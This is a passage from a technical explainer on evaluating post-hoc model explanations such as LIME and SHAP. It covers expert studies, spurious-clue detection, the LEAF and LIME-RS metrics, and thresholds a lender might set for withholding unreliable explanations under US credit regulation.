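The score can also penalise a correct explanation. A small tumour may be a good reason not to recommend chemotherapy, so a model that follows the guidelines could give tumour size a negative attribution for that treatment. The formula counts this as a disagreement because it awards the point only for attributions above zero. It also never awards a point for a feature of medium importance.

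Features outside the guidelines don't affect the score, although Shah and colleagues trained the model on many of them. An explanation could therefore score 1 even if it correctly showed that the model relied mainly on an irrelevant column, as long as the six guideline features had positive attributions.

Once other tests have shown that the attributions are correct, agreement with guidelines suggests that the model relies on factors that doctors accept. Without those tests, agreement shows only that the explanation includes factors a doctor would expect. In the study, SHAP agreed better than LIME with the guidelines for targeted therapy, even though the two methods had similar average surrogate fidelity.

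Shah and colleagues collected clinical ratings from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, and SHAP generally scored higher. A clinician can judge some of these qualities, such as whether an explanation is understandable and detailed enough, but can't judge others, such as whether it is complete, without seeing what the model used.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Two experiments tested whether explanations improve fraud analysts' decisions, instead of relying on the analysts' opinions. Both used purchases from a real online retailer and the retailer's own fraud model, which gives each purchase a risk score. The retailer's system automatically approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with high scores, so analysts mainly review purchases whose scores don't clearly indicate whether they are fraudulent.

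*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) ran an experiment with three professional analysts. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then the details with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. Each explanation listed six features and came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts, using a design closer to their normal work.

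| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Analyst's options | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measure of a good decision | Accuracy | Money lost through mistakes |
| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Dummy explanations | None | Random features; irrelevant features |

The irrelevant features included the seconds in the time of purchase and the last two digits of the buyer's internet address. Percent dollar regret, the 2022 measure of money lost, compares the cost of the analysts' mistakes with the revenue from perfect decisions. A missed fraud costs three times the value of the purchase. Blocking an honest customer costs 0.8 times the value, because the customer may pay another way and will probably come back.

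The next table shows the results of both experiments.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Regret, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 66 | 10.0% |
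| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

In 2021, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the recovery was not statistically significant. In 2022, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or regret, and they slowed the analysts down overall. Results with real explanations were similar to those with random or irrelevant features.

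The different fraud rates alone make the two sets of accuracy figures hard to compare. An analyst who approved everything would be right 50% of the time in the 2021 experiment and 85% of the time in the 2022 one, and 85% is higher than the accuracy in any of the seven conditions. But if fraudulent and honest purchases have the same average value, approving everything gives a regret of (0.15 × 3) / (0.85 × 4), or about 13%, which is worse than in any condition. LIME had the highest accuracy in 2022 but also the highest regret, although neither difference from the score alone was significant.

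Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate may also have affected the analysts' judgement in 2021. Analysts who expect little fraud will miss a lot of it when half the purchases are fraudulent. But the second experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change reversed the result.

Explanations could still be useful despite the 2022 finding. With 500 purchases per condition, the margin of error for a difference in accuracy is about five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a smaller benefit. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, with the dummy explanations last. By then they may have learned to ignore explanations, which would hide any harm from the dummy explanations. Neither experiment established whether the attributions were correct, so a more faithful method might do better.

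The analysts' opinions were a better guide to relevance than to usefulness. They felt sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the score alone, but LIME didn't improve their decisions. They recognised that something was wrong with the dummy explanations, and rated the available information as much poorer than when they saw no explanation. Experts can evidently spot irrelevant features, but the experiment didn't test whether they can spot a wrong explanation made of relevant ones.

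The explanations from 2021 suggest that this would be difficult. LIME and SHAP shared only 41% of their features on average, about two and a half out of six. An analyst could find both lists reasonable, yet they can't both be the model's six most important features. LIME also named the same feature in 90% of its explanations. This is correct if the model relies on that feature almost everywhere, but sampling too widely can produce the same pattern, and an analyst can't tell which is the case.

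### Neurosurgeons' ratings of heatmaps

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) compared doctors' ratings of explanations with technical measures. The study's neural network classified brain tumours as lower or higher grade from four types of MRI scan of the same patient, with an average accuracy of 88%. Sixteen explanation methods, including LIME, produced heatmaps of the areas that mattered to the prediction. Six neurosurgeons rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgement.

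One surgeon praised a heatmap for locating the tumour on a type of scan called FLAIR, but scored it only 75 out of 100 because it should have prioritised another type, T1C. The same group of doctors said they look mostly at these two types, and one spends 90% of the time on T1C. This is useful information about how doctors read scans, but if the network relied on FLAIR, the heatmap was right and the surgeon marked it down for a fault in the network.

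To find out which types of scan the network relied on, Jin and colleagues blanked out every combination of the four types and recorded how the accuracy changed. From these changes they calculated a Shapley value for each type. A heatmap passes this test, which doesn't use doctors' opinions, if it ranks the four types in the same order as their Shapley values.

They also computed how much of each heatmap lay inside the tumour, giving more weight to the more important types of scan. They point out that this score measures plausibility if the tumour outline represents what doctors expect the network to use. The same formula can measure correctness if the researchers have built the data so that they know what the network learned.

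The neurosurgeons' ratings correlated only modestly with computed measures of plausibility, at 0.43, 0.43 and 0.26. Even at 0.43, the measure accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the ratings, so a developer can't simply replace the doctors with an automatic score. The doctors also agreed little with one another, scoring 0.16 on one standard scale and −0.017 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the 16 methods correctly showed how the network decided or how good its decision was.

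### Faults that reviewers don't know to look for

Experts may read a model's explanations to look for hidden faults. Explanations helped students find one in the husky and wolf test, but the snow that the model relied on was easy to see. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests the harder case where reviewers don't know what to look for.

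Researchers trained image models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a false clue to every training image in one class. The clue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a model had learned the clue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as flawed if the clue moved more than 85% of these images into its class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

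They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only half of the groups about possible false clues. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: SmoothGrad, which highlights influential pixels; TCAV, which measures how much a named concept, such as stripes, affects the prediction; or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

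| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group's median rating fell below 3, so no group clearly rejected the flawed model. SmoothGrad and TCAV had some effect, since the median rating was one point lower for the flawed model than for the sound one. But a developer who received a middling rating of 3 would have little reason to withdraw the model. With a warning, only people who saw TCAV rejected the flawed model.

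Explanations can also raise false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues gave a sound model an X-ray with a hospital tag, the pixel-highlighting methods tended to highlight the tag although the model ignored it. Relying on the tag would be a real fault, so a radiologist who saw it highlighted could wrongly object to the model. If a model does rely on the tag but none of the X-rays under review has one, the explanations can't highlight it, and the radiologist may never suspect a problem.

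The background blur was hard to detect even with the technical measures, because a heatmap can highlight the background without showing that the blur mattered. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LIME, but it would have a similar problem, as with the sepia-toned photographs. The participants in their study weren't domain experts. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and the task needed little specialist knowledge. A radiologist might notice a suspicious tag sooner, but would have no advantage in finding a clue that people can't see.

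*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown false clues, and proposed a score for comparing them. Such a score can show that an explanation contains traces of the fault, but not whether a busy expert would notice them.

### Practical obstacles

Specialists are scarce. The retailer had only three fraud analysts for this work, so the researchers had to vary the explanations between purchases rather than between groups of analysts. Jin and colleagues had six neurosurgeons. They also found that only 8% of 102 papers on explaining medical-imaging models included a study with physicians.

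Experts also have little time, and they may behave differently in a study. One fraud analyst said the 2022 experiment was much less stressful than ordinary work because there were fewer purchases to review. Some analysts checked the feature values in the explanations against the purchase records, which they might not have done on a normal day. Another analyst worked faster by ignoring explanations that didn't make sense. Reading carefully during a study can therefore make explanations look more useful, or slower to use, than they would be in practice.

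An average rating can hide why experts disagree. One neurosurgeon may mark a heatmap down for missing the edge of a tumour and another for highlighting the wrong type of scan. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that evaluations of plausibility should allow for several valid explanations and take account of each person's expertise. Asking experts for their reasons would show whether they actually disagree or interpreted the question differently.

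Some features mean nothing to the expert. Shah and colleagues had to begin their survey by introducing the features, because they had converted categories into numbers to train the model. In a medical image, a large patch may combine areas with different meanings, and Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues point out in *ExpLIMEable* that LIME can't distinguish between those areas. If a highlighted patch contains both a tumour and healthy tissue, a doctor can't tell which the model used.

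The explanation an expert reviews may also change before the next session. Laguna and colleagues built a tool for exploring LIME on brain scans that shows 36 explanations of each image, made with different settings. If a doctor approves one of them and the developer later changes how LIME divides the image into patches, the approval no longer applies to what users see.

For some cases, experts have no particular reason in mind. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), which followed up the fraud experiments, scored how well explanations matched the features that analysts consider important. LIME scored 2.05 for fraudulent purchases and 1.22 for legitimate ones, and scores for the other two methods fell similarly. When analysts find no sign of fraud, they consider all the features about equally important, so any list of six will look arbitrary. A low score for a legitimate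 purchase is therefore weak evidence against the explanation.

### Tasks that experts can do

Experts can give better evidence when the developer already knows the right answer. One way to arrange this is to plant a fault, as Adebayo and colleagues did. The developer trains one sound model and one that relies on something it shouldn't, such as postcode, and checks that changing the postcode changes the second model's decisions. The experts then read explanations from both and say whether each model is fit for use. They should not know which model is which, or what kind of fault to expect.

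This test needs incorrect explanations as well as correct ones. Suppose officers judge a model purely by whether its explanations look sensible, and see equal numbers of the four combinations in the first table. They will be right about the model only when the explanation is correct, so they will score 50%, the same as guessing. If the developer had shown them only correct explanations, they would have scored 100%, and the developer would not have learned that they can't detect incorrect ones.

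Another task is to predict the model's output. The expert reads an explanation of one applicant, sees an altered version of the application and says whether the model would approve it. The developer then runs the model on the altered version to check the prediction. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) describes measuring both how often people's predictions match the model's output and how varied the altered cases are. If the cases vary too little, people could do well after learning about a single feature.

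A loan officer may also predict correctly from experience rather than from the explanation. To allow for this, the developer can ask some officers to make the same predictions after seeing only the application and its score. The most informative cases are those where the model does something an officer wouldn't expect, because experience then leads to the wrong answer.

Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's ability to predict a model's output using explanations didn't indicate how much those explanations would help with the real task. A developer who wants to know whether explanations help officers decide therefore has to measure their decisions and compare them with decisions made using the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a 2018 study of five anaesthetists for omitting this comparison. The doctors did better with a model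 and SHAP explanations than without either, but the model's predictions alone might have produced the whole improvement.

Dummy explanations show whether the content of an explanation matters or only its presence. Random or irrelevant features are easy to recognise, as the fraud analysts showed. A real explanation taken from another applicant with a similar score, with the feature values changed to match the case on screen, is harder to spot because its reasons look sensible. If officers rate this dummy as highly as the real explanation and make the same decisions with it, their approval is not evidence that the real one is correct. The developer should mix real and dummy explanations in random order, so that practice and fatigue affect both equally.

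## Carrying out the assessment before release

Before release, a developer has to combine the results of the fidelity, stability, scope and comprehension checks to decide whether to show, change or withhold the explanation. Two published frameworks help with parts of this work. A fact sheet records what an explanation method can do in general, and a program called LEAF scores the explanation of a single case.

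### A fact sheet for the method

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, list 36 properties, grouped into five dimensions, that developers should record for any explanation method. They also completed a sheet for LIME, and the table gives some of their entries.

| Dimension | What it covers | Entries for LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The models and data the method works with | Explains predictions only; works with any model that outputs a probability or a number |
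| Operational | How people use it and what they need to know | Fixed charts; not causal; for tables, readers must know the field but not machine learning |
| Usability | What matters to the reader | Doesn't generalise beyond the case; can't guide a change precisely |
| Safety | Stability, privacy and misuse | May change between runs; quartile bins may reveal something about the training data |
| Validation | User studies and experiments | Three user studies and three experiments with simulated users |

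Under usability, Sokol and Flach recommend measuring the surrogate's error near the case, near the closest part of the decision boundary and over the whole dataset. These errors can differ widely, because a surrogate that is accurate near the case may still be badly wrong about where a refusal becomes an approval.

The sheet describes LIME in general, so two lenders could publish the same sheet even if LIME fitted one lender's model with an $R^2$ of 0.95 and the other's with 0.40. Entries can also be wrong or out of date. The sheet lists the consistency of LIME's explanations as unstudied, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already tested part of it in 2018, namely whether similar cases get similar explanations. The experiments on misreading make it hard to accept the entry that text and image explanations suit any audience. Sokol and Flach recommend giving each sheet a version number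 so that readers notice updates. A developer can use the sheet as a checklist and attach measurements from the model that users will encounter.

### Scoring one explanation with LEAF

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi presented LEAF (Local Explanation evAluation Framework) in *To trust or not to trust an explanation* in 2021. The developer chooses how many reasons to show, a number they call conciseness. LEAF then explains the same case many times and reports four scores, each with a maximum of 1:

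- Local fidelity is how well the surrogate's classifications agree with the model's in the neighbourhood.
- Local concordance is one minus the gap between the surrogate's output and the model's for the case itself, when the surrogate keeps only the reasons shown.
- Reiteration similarity is the average Jaccard similarity between the lists of reasons from different runs.
- Prescriptivity is how well the surrogate locates a point where the model's decision changes.

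To calculate prescriptivity, LEAF takes the surrogate $g$ with weights $w$ and finds the point $x'$ closest to the case $x$ at which the surrogate's output equals the cut-off $c$. For a linear surrogate, that point is

$$x' = x + \bigl(c - g(x)\bigr)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

LEAF then runs the black-box model $f$ on $x'$ and compares the two outputs:

$$\text{prescriptivity} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lvert f(x') - g(x') \rvert}{\max(c,\, 1-c)}\right)$$

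Amparore and colleagues print the first formula so that it appears to divide by each weight separately. Under that reading, the formula reaches the cut-off only when the explanation has a single feature, so anyone who rewrites the measure should use the version above. The closest point also depends on the units. For example, measuring income in thousands instead of single units changes which features the shortest move alters.

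Suppose an applicant spends 50% of income on debt and scores 0.20, and the lender's cut-off is 0.40. The surrogate matches the model for this applicant and adds 0.01 for every percentage point by which the debt share falls, so it predicts that the applicant would reach the cut-off at 30%. Model scores of 0.28 and 0.52 at that debt share are both 0.12 from the cut-off, so either gives a prescriptivity of 1 − 0.12/0.60, or 0.80. But an applicant who followed the explanation would be refused with a score of 0.28 and approved with 0.52. A developer who wants to give advice therefore has to report whether the model approves $x'$, as well as the prescriptivity score.

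Amparore and colleagues illustrate the measure with a fictional 49-year-old smoker whose predicted heart risk falls from 0.81 to 0.49 after changes to three features, including a drop in systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5. They chose this case because its prescriptivity was high. Making these changes would not necessarily lower her actual risk as it lowers the model's prediction.

In another example, a random forest predicted from ten features whether a person often consumes caffeine, and LEAF scored 50 LIME and 50 SHAP explanations of the same person, each with four reasons. LIME had the higher local fidelity, 0.76 against 0.38, but its local concordance was 0.78 against SHAP's 0.95. SHAP's explanations contained the same four features every time, while LIME's varied. Amparore and colleagues point out that the fidelity comparison favours LIME, because LEAF draws its test points as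 LIME does and LIME minimises its error on such points. SHAP's concordance is imperfect because its four largest attributions bring the total to only 0.67, while the model's output is 0.72. People often prefer SHAP because its attributions add up exactly, but they no longer do once the screen leaves out some of the features.

SHAP's perfect stability also depended on the small number of features. By default, the general version of SHAP evaluates at most 2,048 combinations of features, plus two more for each feature. It can therefore evaluate all 1,024 combinations of ten features, but with fifteen features there are 32,768, so it has to sample and its explanations start to vary between runs. After testing datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, Amparore and colleagues concluded that SHAP is not more stable than LIME in general.

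They also used LEAF to compare six types of model on the drug data. LIME's explanations were highly stable only for the linear and logistic models, which were right about 58% and 59% of the time. The neural network was right 90% of the time, but neither LIME nor SHAP explained it well by most of the measures. A developer who chose a model by its LEAF scores alone would therefore have picked one much less accurate than the neural network.

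### A complete test on film recommendations

*Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2021) tests LIME-RS, a version of LIME that explains why a system recommended a film to a particular user. Each explanation is a list of weighted genres. Ordinary sampling could label *The Matrix* a western, so LIME-RS fits its surrogate to real films instead, drawing popular ones more often.

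The researchers used three datasets of film ratings: MovieLens 1M with 6,040 users, MovieLens Small with 610 and Yahoo! Movies with 7,636. They trained two recommenders on each dataset, both using the films' genres. Att-Item-kNN combines similarity in genre with users' past ratings, and the Vector Space Model (VSM) places users and films in one space and recommends the films that best match the user. They explained each user's top recommendation ten times, changing only the random seed.

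The researchers measured stability as constancy, which is calculated separately for each position in the list. It is the share of a user's explanations in which the most frequent genre at that position appears there. If "science fiction" comes first in seven of a user's ten explanations, the constancy of the first position is 0.7 for that user. The researchers then averaged over all users. Their other measure, adherence, is the share of explanations in which none of the first $k$ genres belongs to the film, so a lower score is better despite the name.

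| Dataset | Recommender | Constancy, 1st genre | Constancy, 3rd genre | Constancy, 5th genre | First genre not the film's | None of first three the film's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | Att-Item-kNN | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 28% | 5% |
| MovieLens 1M | VSM | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 54% | 11% |
| MovieLens Small | Att-Item-kNN | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 24% | 2% |
| MovieLens Small | VSM | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 44% | 4% |
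| Yahoo! Movies | Att-Item-kNN | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 36% | 5% |
| Yahoo! Movies | VSM | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 10% | 0.2% |

With Att-Item-kNN on MovieLens 1M, the genre that most often came first did so in 91% of a user's explanations on average, but the genre that most often came fifth did so in only 57%. The lowest possible score over ten runs is 10%, because some genre must appear in each position at least once, and genres picked at random from the 18 in MovieLens would score about 22%.

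Constancy also doesn't directly measure how likely a user is to notice a change. If one genre comes first in 91% of a user's runs and another comes first in the rest, two visits to the same page will show different first genres about 16% of the time (2 × 0.91 × 0.09). If the fourth and fifth genres swap places, both positions lose constancy even though the list still contains the same five genres. The right measure depends on whether the screen ranks the genres or just shows them as a set.

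The last column looks reassuring only because an explanation counts as a success if just one of its three genres matches. Explaining *Titanic* as "war, western, romance" would count as a success because "romance" matches.

LIME-RS may name genres that a film lacks because it fits one set of weights to many other films. If the recommender scores war films highly for this user, "war" gets a large weight. That weight may describe the recommender correctly, but it doesn't explain why a romance was recommended. A developer could remove every genre that the film lacks before showing the list. This would eliminate the misses, but the developer would learn nothing more about what the recommender used.

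A program that printed the film's own genres in alphabetical order, without using the recommender, would get perfect scores on both tests. The experiment can therefore reveal bad explanations, but it can't confirm that an explanation is right. To test that, a developer could delete the named genre from the film's record, rerun the recommender and see whether the film drops further down the list than when another of its genres is deleted.

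Anelli and colleagues also found that both recommenders did much worse than a list of the most popular films. On MovieLens 1M, they scored 0.023 and 0.017 on nDCG, which is higher when films the user liked are nearer the top, while the popular list scored 0.085. VSM on Yahoo! Movies had the best explanation scores but was among the least accurate at recommending films. Anelli and colleagues conclude that a developer could run LIME-RS just once for that combination, but they warn about the recommender's poor performance. A streaming service would do better to recommend the popular films and label them "popular with other viewers", because that explanation is exactly true and needs no surrogate.

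### An order of work

The film test started from two measures, and neither matched the sentence a viewer would read. Starting with the sentence is better because it determines what the developer has to prove. The next table covers three sentences a lender might put on a screen.

| Sentence | What has to be true | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "High debt counted against this application." | The direction of the effect | Change the debt to low, run the model and see whether the score rises. |
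| "High debt was the main reason." | The size of the effect compared with all others | Do the same for every feature and compare the changes. |
| "With low debt, we would have approved the loan." | The decision after the change | Change the debt to low, run the model and compare the score with the cut-off. |

The same LIME bar could lead to three different sentences about the loan applicant with no steady income and high debt. "High debt counted against this application" is true, because low debt would raise the score from 0.2 to 0.3. "High debt was the main reason" is false, because the lack of a steady income matters just as much. A promise that low debt would bring approval is also false, because 0.3 is below the cut-off of 0.40.

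The developer can also make an explanation safer by constraining the model. For *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018), Hall trained a credit-card model in which the predicted risk of default can only move in one direction as each feature rises. One reason he derives for a refusal is "Most recent payment is 2 months delayed". In this model, a longer delay never lowers any customer's predicted risk, so the developer doesn't have to check the direction for each case.

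The developer should next test fidelity for each case. Hall recommends always reporting how well LIME's surrogate fits, and his example shows why. He trained a model on artificial data with four useful features and eight noise features, then explained three cases, one with a low score, one with a middling score and one with a high score.

| Case | Model's output | Surrogate's output | Intercept | $R^2$ |
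|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Middling score | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| High score | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

With a cut-off of 0.40, the surrogate for the middling case would explain a decision that the model didn't make. All four useful features had negative attributions in that case, mostly because the intercept was high, and a reader who sees only the bars can't know that. For the high-scoring case, the surrogate's output was close to the model's, but its $R^2$ was the lowest of the three, and LIME gave the largest attribution to a noise feature. SHAP gave the same feature only a small attribution. Comparing the surrogate's output with the model's would have caught the fault in the middling explanation but missed this one, so the developer needs to check $R^2$ as well. Hall considers explanations from badly fitting surrogates likely to be unacceptable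 and suggests trying another kind of surrogate, such as a decision tree.

An average over all cases can hide a group for which the explanations fail. Suppose a lender tests explanations for 900 employed and 100 self-employed applicants. The stated main reason is wrong for 27 of the employed (3%) and 24 of the self-employed (24%), but the overall error rate is only 5.1%. The rate could be higher for the self-employed because the training data contain few of them, or because LIME's copies combine self-employment with years of service at one employer. Sokol and Flach recommend checking an explanation's correctness across several groups in the data, although their aim is to measure how far the explanation generalises.

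The groups should include those protected by law, applicants with missing data and applicants close to the cut-off. If the lender explains only refusals, the test cases should be refusals too. Small groups need enough cases, because even when 30 explanations contain no errors, the true error rate can still be almost 10%.

The developer then tests stability for the number of reasons the screen will show. If the third reason keeps changing even with more copies, the screen can show only two reasons, or all the features that appear in third place.

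Once the reasons are settled, the developer can write the statement of scope. Sokol and Flach want an explanation to come with the conditions under which it holds. For a refused loan, these include which application and model version the reasons apply to, what the lender compared the applicant with, and whether the reasons show how to get approval. The developer tests comprehension with real users last, because changing the wording or number of reasons would make the results obsolete. When the lender retrains the model, the developer has to repeat the fidelity and stability tests, even if the screen looks the same.

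### Setting thresholds and withholding explanations

No value of $R^2$ is good enough for every purpose. A wrong genre beside a film costs little, but an applicant with a wrong reason may spend a year fixing something that never mattered. The developer can derive a limit from these costs. Let $p$ be the chance that an explanation is wrong, $C$ the cost of showing a wrong one, $B$ the benefit of showing a right one and $W$ the cost of withholding it. Showing the explanation costs less on average when

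$$p < \frac{W + B}{C + B}$$

Suppose a loan officer can write the reasons by hand for 20 in working time, a wrong explanation costs 300 in complaints and harm, and the automatic version helps the applicant as much as the handwritten one. With $W$ = 20 and $C$ = 300, the limit is 20/300, or 6.7%. A film service might lose nothing by withholding explanations, and a wrong genre might annoy viewers four times as much as a right one pleases them. The limit is then 1/5, or 20%. LIME-RS named a wrong first genre 28% of the time for Att-Item-kNN on MovieLens 1M, which would exceed even this higher limit.

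These limits apply to the chance of a wrong explanation, which $R^2$ doesn't measure directly. To connect the two, the developer can test the displayed sentence on the model for past applications and count how often it is false at each level of $R^2$. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Surrogate's $R^2$ | Applications | False sentences | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 400 | 12 | 3% |
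| 0.8 to 0.9 | 300 | 18 | 6% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Below 0.6 | 100 | 35 | 35% |

With a limit of 6.7%, the lender would show explanations with an $R^2$ of at least 0.8 and withhold the other 30%. But with 18 false sentences in 300, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%. To be confident of staying below the limit, the lender would have to require an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 and withhold 60%, or test more applications. The developer should confirm the chosen threshold on new cases, since a threshold tends to look better on the data used to pick it.

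Some faults justify withholding an explanation whatever its $R^2$: the surrogate's output is on the wrong side of the cut-off, the main reason changes between runs, or the displayed sentence fails when the developer tests it on the model. Testing a sentence takes only one more run of the model, so the lender can do it for every applicant. Like a removal test, this test can reject a correct explanation when either of two features is enough for approval. An officer should then look at both features together.

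The lender should count how many explanations it withholds in each group, because a strict threshold could protect self-employed applicants from wrong reasons but leave most of them without any explanation.

When an explanation falls below the threshold, it is usually safer for the developer to withhold it and tell the user plainly that no reliable explanation is available than to show it with a quality score. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users the estimated faithfulness of each explanation, and Amparore and colleagues want quality scores to accompany every explanation so that users can reject poor ones. But a loan officer who sees "faithfulness 90%" may take it for the chance that the applicant will default, or that the recommendation is right. Even an officer who understands the number can't tell which of the three reasons is doubtful. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggested using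 the estimate to choose between types of surrogate, which is easier to defend because the developer knows what the estimate means.

### What regulators and lenders have asked for

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2022-03* (2022), a lender can't excuse a missing or inaccurate statement of reasons by arguing that its technology is too complicated to understand. According to a note in the circular, post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and lenders who use them must still be able to validate their accuracy.

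The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, but this did not repeal the act or the regulation. A lender that finds LIME's reasons unreliable for some applicants therefore still has to get accurate reasons another way, such as by querying the model directly, having an officer make the decision or using a model that people can read.

The circular doesn't specify a test. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, tried several for *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), working with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University. They examined tools from seven companies, along with open-source tools such as SHAP, on models for consumer lending. The study covers fidelity, consistency and usability. Usability included whether a tool could help a lender find a less discriminatory model. The 2023 update added the requirements banks face when managing the risks of their models.

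FinRegLab is cautiously optimistic about evaluating explanation tools. Its summary of policy findings, *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), reports that lenders can do this systematically without knowing the right explanation in advance, for example by comparing the tools with one another and with objective benchmarks. The benchmarks matter more, because tools can agree on a wrong reason if they both create unrealistic applicants. Correct tools can also disagree when they answer different questions, as LIME and SHAP do in the loan example. Disagreement is still an easy way to find cases worth testing. In Hall's example, it would have drawn attention to the noise feature at the top of LIME's list.

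A more recent proposal for lenders, *Unlocking the Black Box* (2025), assesses credit models on inherent interpretability, global explanations, local explanations, consistency and complexity. It argues that LIME and SHAP can make complex models with better predictions as explainable as simpler ones. That depends on how explainability is measured. The weights of a logistic regression are the model itself, whereas a LIME chart for a neural network can look just as clear and be wrong. None of the five criteria is fidelity to the model, so a lender using this framework would have to test that separately.
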